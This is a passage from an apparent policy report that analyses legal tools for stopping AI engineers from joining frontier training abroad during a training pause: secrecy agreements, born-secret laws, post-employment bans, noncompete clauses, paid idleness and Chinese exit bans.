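The U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980) is the leading case on how far such an agreement can go. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed a promise not to publish anything about the agency, during or after his employment, without its approval. After he left, he published a book about CIA activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. The Court held that skipping the review broke his duty of trust, whatever the book contained, and that the government could take all his profits from it, including about $60,000 in advances.

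The majority chose this remedy because it thought nominal damages would deter nobody and a jury trial for punitive damages might force the CIA to reveal some of the secrets that the agreement protected. Justice Stevens, writing for three dissenters, compared Snepp's promise to a private employee's noncompete clause, which courts enforce only within limits. The majority replied in a footnote that law meant to preserve competition had no bearing on the CIA's contract to protect intelligence sources.

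*Snepp* would help a government that wanted AI engineers to sign contracts with it. The case suggests that such a contract can bind a person long after the job ends, cover more than secrets, and let the government take the money earned by breaking it. But Snepp had promised to submit manuscripts for review, and he remained free to work for whomever he liked. The Court also relied on a statute that required the CIA's director to protect intelligence sources and methods. It said the agency could have imposed reasonable restrictions even without a signed agreement, but it was discussing the government's own employees. Ana and Bo work for a private company and have made no promises to the government.

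### Nuclear secrets that need no stamp

The Atomic Energy Act applies even to people who never promised to keep a secret. Its category of Restricted Data includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, except data the government has removed from the category. People call this information "born secret" because it is restricted as soon as it exists, before any official reviews it. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a new bomb design at home could not lawfully pass it on.

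Under Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classification, information stays unclassified until an authorised official classifies it. The official may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

Scher cites the born-secret rule as a precedent for stopping the spread of AI research ideas. He also mentions the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of a patent application, even a private inventor's, if disclosure would harm national security.

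The courts have barely tested the born-secret rule on people who never had access to government secrets, and no appellate court has decided whether it is constitutional when applied to them. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, had no clearance and had put the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish. Before an appeals court could rule, a newspaper printed a letter with much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

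### Could AI know-how become secret after engineers have learned it?

The present executive order would let the government do this only in part. A training recipe a lab developed with its own money belongs to the lab. If the government paid for further work, it could classify the results, but a contract signed in 2027 would not give it control of what Ana and Bo learned in 2025. Congress would probably have to pass a statute like the Atomic Energy Act.

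Supporters of such a statute would have some good arguments. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent, since it already covers information that private people produce. Some methods could still be kept secret, because commercial secrecy has kept each lab's best recipes out of print and only some hundreds of people know them. Classification would also close the publication gap in the export rules, because the exclusion for published information covers only unclassified technology. A secrecy law regulates speech, but it can also limit employment. A bomb designer can hardly join a foreign bomb programme without disclosing Restricted Data, and an engineer who led a frontier training run might find it equally hard to lead another one abroad without using the secret parts of the first.

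The difficulties begin with people who already know the methods. If the methods became secret tomorrow, Bo would already have information that the government could not clear him to receive. He and Ana might have invented a method together that they could no longer lawfully discuss. Dev and his British colleagues in London would know similar things, and so would Chen in Hangzhou.

Restricted knowledge would also be much harder to define for AI than it was for bombs. Few people need to know how to design a warhead, but the methods used to train a language model are also used to train systems that detect tumours in scans, which the draft treaty would allow. A broad definition would put millions of programmers at risk of committing a crime in their ordinary work, while a narrow one would miss much of what makes Ana useful to a new employer. Scher concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small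 pieces of knowledge and hard to secure. *The Progressive* case also gives little idea of how courts would apply the First Amendment to such a law.

Another problem is that prosecutors may have to confirm a secret in open court to convict someone of leaking it. William Colby, a former CIA director, described this problem in a letter that the Supreme Court quoted in *Snepp*. Prosecuting someone for teaching a secret training method could reveal to every lab outside the pause which method was worth having.

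Secrecy might also interfere with the treaty. If the United States had classified what former researchers know, each of them would need permission to discuss it in the interviews with Chinese officials that the 2025 draft provides for. The government could grant that permission in advance, but it would then be agreeing to share the classified knowledge with China.

A narrow law on unpublished methods still seems defensible. It could deter people from selling documents to a foreign lab or holding training sessions for one. It would do much less to stop engineers from taking their general skill there, since no list of secret methods would cover it.

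A government might achieve more by paying idled engineers a salary on condition that they sign a lifelong secrecy agreement and accept some limits on their next job. After *Snepp*, an American court might well enforce the secrecy agreement and let the government recover money earned by breaking it. But the engineers with the best foreign offers would be the least likely to sign, and they may be the ones the government most wants to keep.

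### Vetting at the AI labs

Governments and labs have so far vetted people to keep spies out, but have not restricted where those people work next. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for faster clearances for people in the industry, so that they could work more easily with the intelligence agencies on security. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed several agencies to help AI developers protect their work from insiders as well as hackers, but did not propose that lab staff hold clearances. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited which employees could see sensitive algorithms and had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Defense Department's classified networks, it announced that some of its cleared employees would take part.

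Scher suggests stricter conditions for a halt. Researchers who could easily return to forbidden work might have to do their permitted work in secured rooms like those intelligence agencies use, without personal devices and on monitored computers. He proposes this to detect violations during working hours, so it would not affect someone who resigns and leaves.

Nobody outside the labs can say what share of frontier staff would fail the citizenship test, because the companies do not publish their employees' nationalities. Counts of foreign-born AI workers would overstate that share, since naturalised citizens can qualify. The contributor lists behind the estimate of 5,000 engineers give a rough worldwide minimum. Of the 2,708 names, 544, or 20 percent, come from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi papers, and presumably almost none of those people are Americans. Including foreign citizens at American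 labs and most of Google's London staff would raise the figure.

An American clearance programme would therefore miss at least a fifth of the relevant people, and China would have to bind its engineers under its own laws. If the United States let only cleared people work on frontier models, Bo would also lose his job and have a reason to look for one abroad.

### Laws that limit the next job

#### The Emirates case

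In January 2019 Reuters described Project Raven, in which former American intelligence staff hacked phones and computers for the United Arab Emirates. They had begun under an American contractor that had US government permission for its work. In 2016 an Emirati company, DarkMatter, took over the project, and some of the Americans went to work for it.

Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke settled with the US Justice Department in September 2021. They agreed to pay about $1.7 million between them, give up any security clearances, never hold a US clearance again, and accept limits on their future employment. In return, the department deferred prosecution on charges of computer offences and of providing defence services without a licence, which US officials had told them they needed. Gericke was no longer a US citizen by then, but the department still charged him over the earlier work.

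The government had to rely on hacking and arms-export law because it had no general ban on working for a foreign state. Section 3073a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (2021), which covered former intelligence staff, only required agencies to make people in certain posts agree to report such work for two years, and someone who reported a job properly could keep it.

#### The American rule since 2022

Congress rewrote the section in March 2022, six months after the settlement, and made it stricter that December. Under the current U.S. Code, agency heads designate posts with access to exceptionally sensitive matters, which contractors' staff can also hold. For 30 months after leaving such a post, a person may not do work related to national security, intelligence, the military or internal security for any foreign government, or for a company that a foreign government controls or largely finances.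 The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria.

An agency head may waive either ban for up to five years at a time, after finding that the job would not harm national security. The agency can withdraw a waiver on 60 days' notice, and time under a waiver does not count towards the 30 months. Former staff must also report any foreign work of this kind when they accept it and every year afterwards, with no end date. Anyone who breaks either ban or deliberately fails to report can be imprisoned for five years.

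The 2022 changes applied only to people who held designated posts after Congress passed them. For the permanent ban, Congress also required agencies to tell their staff how to opt out of a designated post. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* says that its intelligence staff will be told whether their post is covered, either when they are hired, while they work there or as they leave. A parallel law, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on former members of the armed forces accepting post-service employment*, restricts people who have left the military. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it covers security-related work for "countries of concern" and bodies under their control.

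#### Australia's time limits

Australia introduced restrictions after reports that former Western military pilots were training Chinese ones. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Authorisation requirements*, former members of the country's armed forces, defence department and submarine agency have needed permission since May 2024 to work for a foreign military or government body. The requirement can also cover work for state-owned enterprises. Unlike the American ban, it applies even if the work has nothing to do with security. A second rule requires every Australian citizen and permanent resident to get permission before training a foreign government in military tactics or in the use of listed military technology.

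*Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets* (2026), a factsheet from the Australian Department of Defence, states that former staff need no permission to work for the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or New Zealand, and that the department does not want to stop them from working overseas. The maximum penalty for unauthorised work for a foreign military is 20 years in prison, four times the American maximum. Prosecutors have started to use the law, and in 2026 they charged an army reservist with this offence, according to *Thinking about working overseas?* from the Department of Veterans' Affairs.

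Each former role has its own restriction period, which is meant to last until the person's knowledge has lost most of its value. In July 2026 the Australian Department of Defence proposed lengthening the period from one year to five for air traffic controllers, air base guards and air force police, and from five years to ten for one group of business analysts. The department said the longer periods would reflect the sensitivity of the information or match those of similar jobs, but it published no measurement of how quickly the knowledge loses value.

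An AI version could restrict people who ran large training runs for longer than those who built the user interface, and exempt work in participating states. But know-how would barely go out of date during a successful pause, so by Australia's reasoning the restriction might have to last as long as the pause.

### How these duties would apply to Ana and Bo

Ana probably has no clearance, because commercial model training does not require one. If she once had one for a project with an intelligence agency that designated her post, section 3073a would bar her from security work for the Indian government for 30 months. It could also bar her from work related to defence or intelligence at a laboratory that the Indian government largely financed. A privately funded chatbot company in Bangalore could still hire her immediately.

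Congress could write a similar law for frontier labs. It would designate the posts that involve the most valuable know-how and forbid anyone who had held one to train frontier models for an employer outside the pause. This would add little to a rewritten export rule on US persons in Ana's case, but it would matter more for Bo, whom that rule would no longer bind once he left the country. A duty attached to a former post need not depend on citizenship or address, and section 3073a defines the people it covers by the post they held.

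The United States would find that duty as hard to enforce in India as the export rule, but it could try to seize property Bo had left behind, such as shares in his old lab. Taking his money might be the more realistic threat, as it was in *Snepp*.

Congress gave intelligence staff notice and a chance to leave before the lifetime ban applied to them. To treat Bo the same way, Congress would have to pass the AI law before a pause, while he could still turn down the designated post. He might then leave for Bangalore before the law took effect, taking the know-how the law was meant to keep in the country.

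## Noncompete clauses and garden leave

If a government tries to bind AI engineers by statute, they have time to leave while legislators debate it. Employers avoid this problem by putting the restriction in the employment contract, which engineers sign when they take the job. Google DeepMind, for example, reportedly keeps some researchers from joining a rival for up to a year. Such clauses could in principle be used in a training pause from its first day, but their force depends heavily on local law, and the employer decides whether to go to court over them.

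### Restricting the job or the information

A noncompete clause takes effect when the job ends, and it usually bars the former employee from joining or starting a competing business. Garden leave comes before the job ends, so the employee still owes her employer loyalty and can't start work for anyone else. An employer can use garden leave and then a noncompete, although many contracts deduct the time on garden leave from the noncompete period.

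An engineer bound only by a confidentiality duty can join a rival the day after she quits, as long as she keeps her old employer's secrets. Employers often want a noncompete as well because its breach is easier to detect. They can find out from a website where she works, but they can't hear what she tells her new colleagues.

Trade-secret law protects secrets even without a contract. US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue anyone who improperly takes, reveals or uses it. Stealing one to benefit a foreign government is also a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and computing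 systems to a personal account.

The copied files made the case against Ding much easier to prove. An engineer who takes only know-how leaves no such evidence, and courts are wary of treating what she remembers as stolen. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal court can forbid threatened misuse of trade secrets, but it cannot do so by preventing someone from taking a job. Any conditions it puts on the new job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows".

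Some state courts accept the inevitable-disclosure doctrine, which lets an employer block a former employee from taking a job that would inevitably involve using its trade secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law kept a PepsiCo manager out of a new post at Quaker Oats for several months, reasoning that he could not do the job without drawing on PepsiCo's plans for its sports drinks. An employer could use the doctrine against an engineer who knows which training methods fail at scale. California's courts have rejected it because it creates a noncompete that the employee never signed.

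### Where noncompetes bind

#### California and the failed federal rule

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain people from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Its exceptions, such as the one for people who sell a company and promise not to compete with the buyer, don't cover ordinary employees. Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, so the rule applies to a large share of frontier AI engineers.

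Since January 2024, section 16600.5 has extended the ban to contracts signed in other states. An employer may not try to enforce a void noncompete, no matter where or when the employee signed it, and the employee can sue for damages and legal costs if it does. A researcher who signed a noncompete in Texas could therefore move to a lab in San Francisco and ask a California court for protection. But California can't control courts in other states, so a Texas court might still apply Texas law and order him to stop working there.

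Many other states enforce noncompetes that their courts consider reasonable. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule banning nearly all noncompetes. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that the rule would have invalidated thirty million existing contracts. A federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect. On 5 September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals, and it has since preferred to challenge noncompetes case by case, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. It formally withdrew the rule on 12 February 2026 (Orrick, *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions*, 2026).

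The Texas court held that the FTC had no authority to make such a rule. An agency that used only its general powers to impose noncompetes on AI engineers nationwide could expect a similar challenge. Congress could impose them by statute, and the statute would override California's ban.

#### The United Kingdom

Under English law, a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer persuades a court that it is reasonable, meaning that it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically lasting around six months. Courts accept more than twelve months only in exceptional cases.

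Many employees obey clauses that a court would reject. The loser of a case generally pays the winner's legal costs, and in a YouGov survey that the department cites, about half of respondents thought their employer was likely to enforce the clause. This caution would help a pause somewhat, but probably less in the cases that matter most, because a foreign lab that badly wanted an engineer could offer to pay the engineer's lawyers.

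Google DeepMind's noncompete clauses are the best-known example in AI. They reportedly last six to twelve months (Fortune, 2025), and researchers stay on the payroll during that time, so in effect the clauses resemble garden leave. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes.

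The clauses have not kept DeepMind's researchers from its competitors for long. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year to August 2026, 60 percent went to three direct rivals: 25 percent to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to figures from the data firm Zeki that Fortune (2026) published. The figures don't show how many of these people had a noncompete or how long they waited before starting their new jobs.

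British governments have talked about restricting noncompetes since 2016. In 2023 the Conservative government promised a three-month limit but never legislated. In a 2025 working paper, the Labour government asked about a complete ban, a time limit, a ban below a certain salary, and a mixture of these. The paper mentions AI as one of the highly paid fields in which noncompetes reportedly hold back competition. The CMA, Britain's competition authority, supports a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it.

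On 9 October 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate on non-compete clauses, saying that some companies had gone "too far", according to *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law* (James, 2026). The next Budget added almost nothing, but the government will publish its detailed position in early 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *No Further Details Of Non-compete Reform Proposals Included In Budget* (2026). It will first consult on "the wider use of restrictive practices". A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes notice periods and garden leave as the obvious candidates for that consultation. Founders of several technology start-ups had already complained to the government about both, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*.

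Some employers responded to the 2023 reform proposal by lengthening notice periods so that they could rely on garden leave instead of noncompetes, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026). Limiting noncompetes alone might therefore affect who pays for the wait between jobs more than how long the wait lasts.

#### China

China's Labour Contract Law allows noncompetes for senior managers, senior technical staff and other people with a duty of confidentiality. The restriction may last no more than two years, and the employer must pay monthly compensation throughout, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *Non-compete compensation standards clarified* (2025) explains. Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation, an employee who had no access to trade secrets can have the clause declared invalid even after signing it willingly, according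 to Chambers' *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026).

In September 2025 the labour ministry published more detailed guidance, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security's *企业实施竞业限制合规指引* (compliance guidelines for companies that use noncompetes). It is not legally binding, as the law firm HSF Kramer points out, but it indicates what officials regard as fair. It recommends the following:

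- **Who:** People who have only the general knowledge and skills of their industry do not owe a duty of confidentiality, so companies should not bind them.
- **Where:** A clause that covers the whole country or the whole world needs full reasons in the contract.
- **Pay:** Monthly compensation should normally be at least 30 percent of the employee's average wage over the previous year, and at least 50 percent if the restriction lasts longer than a year.
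- **Penalty:** The sum an employee owes for breaking the clause should generally be no more than five times the total compensation.
- **Non-payment:** The employee is free if the employer misses payments for more than three months, or for more than one month after a reminder.

The guidance also urges companies to try other measures first, such as encrypting secrets, limiting who sees them, or moving staff away from secret work for a period before they leave.

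If Chen earned 100,000 yuan a month at the lab in Hangzhou, the lab would have to pay him at least 50,000 yuan a month during a two-year noncompete, or 1.2 million yuan in total. On those terms, the highest normal penalty for breaking the noncompete would be 6 million yuan, somewhat under $1 million. That is a large sum for an engineer, but a foreign government that wants a frontier model could easily pay it. The lab could also ask a court to order him to stop, but the order would be effective only if the court had power over him or his new employer.

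### Why private clauses fit a pause badly

An employer can waive a noncompete. The Chinese guidance lets a company cancel the clause without charge before it takes effect, or end it early by paying about three months' compensation. A lab that had no frontier training to protect and wanted to save on salaries might do this for hundreds of people at once. An insolvent lab couldn't pay people to honor the clause or sue them for breaking it.

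Employers can easily drop a restriction. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that in October 2026 a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce a clause that bars some DeepMind researchers in Britain from ever criticising Google after they leave. Google left the existing contracts unchanged. The clause restricts speech rather than employment, but Google could waive a noncompete in the same way, without any government's agreement.

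Noncompetes also expire too soon to cover a twenty-year pause. China caps them at two years. Employers can't simply ask for longer terms, since the courts that enforce these clauses do so partly because they are short.

The clauses also restrict competition, whereas a pause is meant to restrict frontier training. A foreign defence ministry that trains a model for its own use may not count as a competitor of a company that sells chatbots, so a clause against joining competitors might not cover it. But the clause could stop an idled engineer from taking a permitted job at a nearby rival lab, such as working on medical software or making existing models safer. A pause needs nearly the opposite effect, letting experts move easily among participating states but not to frontier training outside them.

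A court might also ask what the employer still has to protect. English courts judge whether a clause was reasonable when the parties signed it, which helps the employer if the pause came later. But a judge does not have to order someone to stop working, and may be reluctant to do so if the lab no longer trains frontier models. The lab could reply that it still sells its existing models and that its methods would be valuable once the pause ended.

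A court in the country where an engineer now works may refuse to enforce a noncompete from a job abroad. Section 27 of the Indian Contract Act of 1872 voids agreements that restrain anyone from practising a lawful profession, and Indian courts generally won't enforce a noncompete after the job has ended. A lab in Bangalore could therefore hire an engineer whose noncompete an English court would uphold.

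### Liang Mong-song

The career of the chip engineer Liang Mong-song suggests how far a noncompete and a court order can restrain someone a foreign company badly wants. Liang was a senior research director at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He left in February 2009 with a two-year noncompete. While it was in force, he taught at universities, first in Taiwan and then at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which has close ties to Samsung. In July 2011, a few months after the noncompete expired, he formally joined Samsung, then TSMC's main challenger in making chips for other companies.

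TSMC sued him that year over its trade secrets. In May 2014 Taiwan's Intellectual Property Court, ruling on appeal, ordered him not to reveal TSMC's secrets and not to work for Samsung until the end of 2015. Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the order in August 2015. The order went well beyond the contract, because it barred him from working for one employer more than three years after his noncompete had run out.

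The order came too late to achieve much. Liang had been at Samsung for almost three years before the 2014 ruling, and by early 2015 Samsung was mass-producing chips with a new transistor design, at about the same time as TSMC or slightly earlier. Liang was free to return to Samsung in January 2016. In October 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which began volume production of a similar generation of chips two years later.

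Observers often credit Liang with both companies' progress, but nobody can say how much of it was due to him. Samsung had a large research staff and a great deal of money, other engineers had also moved from TSMC, and SMIC could still buy most of the foreign equipment it needed. The dates are better evidence of how well the restrictions worked. He kept to the letter of a two-year clause, and Taiwan's courts took about three years to impose a further restriction, which lasted about nineteen months. Neither prevented him from working for TSMC's two most important Asian challengers.

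### South Korea's designated specialists

South Korea benefited from Liang's move and later tried to stop its own engineers from making similar moves, particularly to China. Its special law on national high-tech strategic industries, in force since August 2022, first covered fields such as chips, displays and batteries, in which Korean companies were among the world leaders.

Under the law, a company with a designated strategic technology can ask the industry ministry to designate key employees as specialists. The company can then sign a contract with a specialist that limits moves to foreign companies in the same field for a set time after the job ends and requires the specialist to protect and return information. If the company fears that a specialist will take the technology abroad, it can ask the ministry for records of when that person left and entered the country.

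The state thus helps companies enforce a private restriction in two ways. Its designation is official evidence that the specialist's knowledge deserves protection, which should make a court more willing to enforce the contract. The travel records help the company notice a move it might otherwise discover much later. But the law lets the company and the specialist decide whether to have a contract. The specialist can decline the job restriction by refusing to sign, and the company can let it lapse if it loses interest.

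Korean courts already enforce some ordinary noncompetes against people who join foreign companies. In February 2024 a court in Seoul ordered a former SK hynix chip designer to stop working for the American company Micron, or pay 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day he continued. He had left SK hynix in July 2022 with a two-year restriction, so only about five months of it remained when the court ruled.

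Under a pause, the government could use the same kind of designation for engineers at frontier labs but change the other terms. It would become a party to the contract, so that a lab could not waive it alone. The contract would prohibit work on frontier training outside participating states instead of work for competitors, and would last as long as the pause. The government would pay the compensation, and would sue over a breach if the lab had gone out of business. Such a contract would have little in common with a noncompete clause except that the engineer had signed it. Human rights law governs how far such a duty could restrict a person's choice of work.

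### What noncompetes do to inventors, wages and innovation

Economists know a good deal about noncompetes inside the United States because state laws differ and sometimes change. Michigan is an unusually clean case. The state had refused to enforce noncompetes for most of the twentieth century, but in 1985 its legislature replaced a set of old competition statutes and repealed the ban along with them, apparently without noticing. Employers could suddenly enforce existing noncompetes, and inventors had no chance to change jobs beforehand.

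*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used this change to study how often inventors switch employers. It tracked job changes through patents, which name the inventor and usually the employer. After 1985, job changes among Michigan's inventors fell by about 8 percent relative to those in states that continued to refuse enforcement. The decline was larger among inventors who specialised in a narrow field, as many frontier engineers do.

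In *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming used the home addresses on patents to track inventors' moves between states, again comparing Michigan with other states before and after the 1985 change. After the change, Michigan's inventors became more likely to move to states that did not enforce noncompetes, such as California. The effect was stronger among inventors whose patents were cited more often and who had more collaborators.

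This result is more worrying for a pause than any other in the literature. Enforcing noncompetes kept more people in their jobs but pushed some of the best out of the state. However, patent data miss inventors who move and never patent again, and Michigan's car industry was going through a difficult period, although the analysis took account of that. Moving to California also required no visa and no new language. Moving from London to Bangalore would be harder for an engineer than leaving Detroit was for an inventor, so the effect across borders could be smaller. It could also be larger if foreign governments paid people to come.

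*The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, by Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, examined changes in state law between 1991 and 2014 and found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes lowered earnings, with the largest losses where they are most common. It also lowered the earnings of workers across the state border, because employers there faced less competition for staff. British officials cite research from 2021 that puts the fall in earnings at up to 4 percent.

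The best recent evidence on innovation is *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), in which Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei used every change in state noncompete law from 1991 to 2014 and followed patenting for ten years afterwards. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19 percent. They also checked measures of patent quality and concluded that innovation had fallen, not just the number of trivial patents. Listed companies spent more on research when they could keep their staff, but still innovated less.

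The Department for Business and Trade says that researchers disagree about whether banning noncompetes raises or lowers innovation overall. It cites an FTC estimate that a national ban would either leave research spending unchanged or cut it by up to 8.1 percent. It also cites a 2019 finding that employers offered 14 percent more training in new skills where courts enforced noncompetes to an average degree than where courts did not enforce them.

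Slower innovation is normally a strong argument against noncompetes, but during a pause it would be partly a benefit, because the aim is to slow frontier training. The benefit depends on the noncompete covering only the forbidden work. A broad one would also slow medical and scientific uses of AI. The drop in patents in these studies was spread across all kinds of technology.

### The price of paid idleness

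Participating states could pay engineers to do no frontier work for a year. Paying 10,000 engineers $500,000 each would cost $5 billion, about 6 percent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic recently raised on the stock market. Ten thousand is about twice the estimate of 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, which leaves room for people not counted in that estimate.

The result depends on pay and even more on time. At the 30 and 50 percent rates in China's 2025 guidance, a $500,000 salary gives lower figures of $150,000 and $250,000. The higher figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The table shows the total for 10,000 engineers, without inflation or interest.

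| Yearly payment to each engineer | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 (30 percent of the assumed salary) | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion |
| $250,000 (50 percent) | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| $500,000 (the full assumed salary) | $5 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| $1.5 million (OpenAI's reported average stock pay) | $15 billion | $30 billion | $150 billion | $300 billion |

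China's guidance recommends the 30 percent rate only for restrictions of up to a year, and no Chinese noncompete may last ten years. The columns for longer periods are calculations and do not describe any existing scheme.

Large governments could afford most of these sums, at least for a few years. The payments might achieve little, though, because most of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. If 5 percent of the 10,000 would otherwise have left for a lab outside the pause, and the payments stopped all of them, the government would spend $5 billion to keep 500 people, or $10 million each. If the payments stopped only half of them, the cost would be $20 million for each person kept. The government can't easily pay only the 500, since anyone could claim to have an offer from abroad.

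The payment also has to come with a condition, because an engineer who can collect it for eleven months and then take a job abroad has given up very little. The state could hold back part of the payment until the end of each year, or require people who leave to repay what they received. The payment would then amount to a deferred bonus, and a foreign employer could reimburse anyone who lost it.

Paying engineers to stay at home is probably not the best use of the money, either. The same $5 billion could pay salaries for safety research, monitoring or medical AI, and the public would get some work in return. Engineers may also prefer to work. Paying them to stay at home makes most sense as a stopgap in the first months of a pause, when governments have not yet organised anything else and foreign recruiters are already calling.

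### Ana and Dev under their contracts

Ana's contract would not keep her in San Francisco. California voids any noncompete she signed, including one from an earlier job in another state. Her lab could put her on paid garden leave, but if she is employed at will, as most Americans are, she can resign at any time. A California court might also treat a long compulsory notice period as a noncompete.

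She would still have to leave the lab's files behind and keep its secrets once she was in Bangalore. American trade-secret law covers her conduct abroad because she is a US citizen. If she downloaded training code before she left, the lab could sue her and prosecutors could charge her. If she took only her experience, a court could not use the federal statute to stop her from taking the job just because of what she knows. To bind her by contract, Congress would have to override California's ban on noncompetes and then persuade or require her to sign a new agreement.

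Dev's contract does bind him for a while. Suppose it has a three-month notice period and a six-month noncompete, minus any time on garden leave. If he resigns on 1 March, his lab can keep him at home on full pay until the end of May and out of competing labs until the end of August, so he can start in Bangalore on 1 September. If the law limited noncompetes to three months, with the same deduction, he could start on 1 June. The lab might release him in March if it has closed its frontier team and wants to save his salary.

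He could also ignore the clause and leave early. The lab could ask the High Court in London for an order against him. If he disobeyed it, he would be in contempt of court and could be fined or imprisoned if he came back to Britain. In India, section 27 would be an obstacle for the lab. Indian courts can enforce some British judgments for money, but not an order to stop working, and they can refuse a judgment that conflicts with Indian law. Dev would mainly risk losing what he had left in Britain, such as savings or unvested shares in his old employer. A lab in Bangalore that wanted him in March rather than September could offer to compensate him for those losses.

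## Travel approval and exit bans in China

China can stop Chen from boarding a flight to Bangalore, and it reportedly already makes some of its leading AI staff ask permission before they travel. Ana, Bo and Dev could all board that flight, though export rules, secrecy duties and noncompete clauses might have consequences for them later.

### Four measures that reports call travel bans

News reports about Chinese limits on AI staff usually concern one of four measures with very different consequences, though they often describe any such limit as a travel ban.

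| Measure | Who imposes it | Legal basis | What happens to someone who disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to travel | National or local officials | None needed | No legal penalty, but officials may hold it against the person or the company |
| Passport custody | The employer, sometimes on official instructions | Personnel rules for state and Communist Party staff; doubtful for private companies | Discipline or dismissal |
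| Travel approval | A government agency or a state employer | Secrecy law and personnel rules; nothing published for staff of private AI companies | Discipline for state staff; unclear for staff of private AI companies |
| Exit ban | A court, the police, a ministry or another authority | The Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 and, since September 2026, State Council Order No. 841 | Border officers turn the person back, and evading them is an offence |

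State-owned companies and government offices in China commonly keep the passports of senior staff. Private companies have no general power to do this. The Passport Law forbids any organisation to hold a passport unlawfully, and the Labour Contract Law forbids employers to keep workers' identity documents. An engineer at a private lab could therefore ask the labour authorities for help recovering a passport. The engineer would probably lose the job for doing so, and the complaint would achieve little if officials had told the lab to collect the passports.

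The clearest legal basis for travel approval is the Law on Guarding State Secrets. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need permission to go abroad, both during the job and for a set period afterwards. The American travel rule for people with security clearances does not apply after they resign. However, a private lab's training methods are trade secrets and become state secrets only if the government classifies them.

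Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, distinguish an employer's travel rules from an exit ban. If an official travels without the employer's approval or fails to hand in a passport, that is generally an internal matter. Border officers enforce a restriction only after a legally authorized body has imposed it and notified them. Another authority can still impose a ban even if the employer has approved the trip. In practice, the difference may be small for someone on an approval list, since a ministry that refuses a trip may also be able to order a ban if the person tries to go anyway.

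### Reports since March 2025

The first reports described official advice rather than a formal ban. On 1 March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province had warned leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States. According to Nover's (2025) summary, the officials feared that these people might reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, or that the United States might detain them as leverage in negotiations. The newspaper did not name the officials.

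Later that month, insiders told reporters that DeepSeek employees who worked on its models had to hand in their passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that it was unclear how many of the company's roughly 130 employees this affected, or whether the company or the state had ordered it. If DeepSeek acted alone, it was guarding its trade secrets, perhaps unlawfully. If officials ordered it, the state was already controlling the travel of private AI staff a year before anyone reported that such travel required approval.

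#### The Manus founders

The strongest evidence of an exit ban on AI experts concerns two founders of Manus, a company that makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little human help). Manus began in China and moved to Singapore in July 2025. In December, Meta announced that it was buying the company, for about $2 billion.

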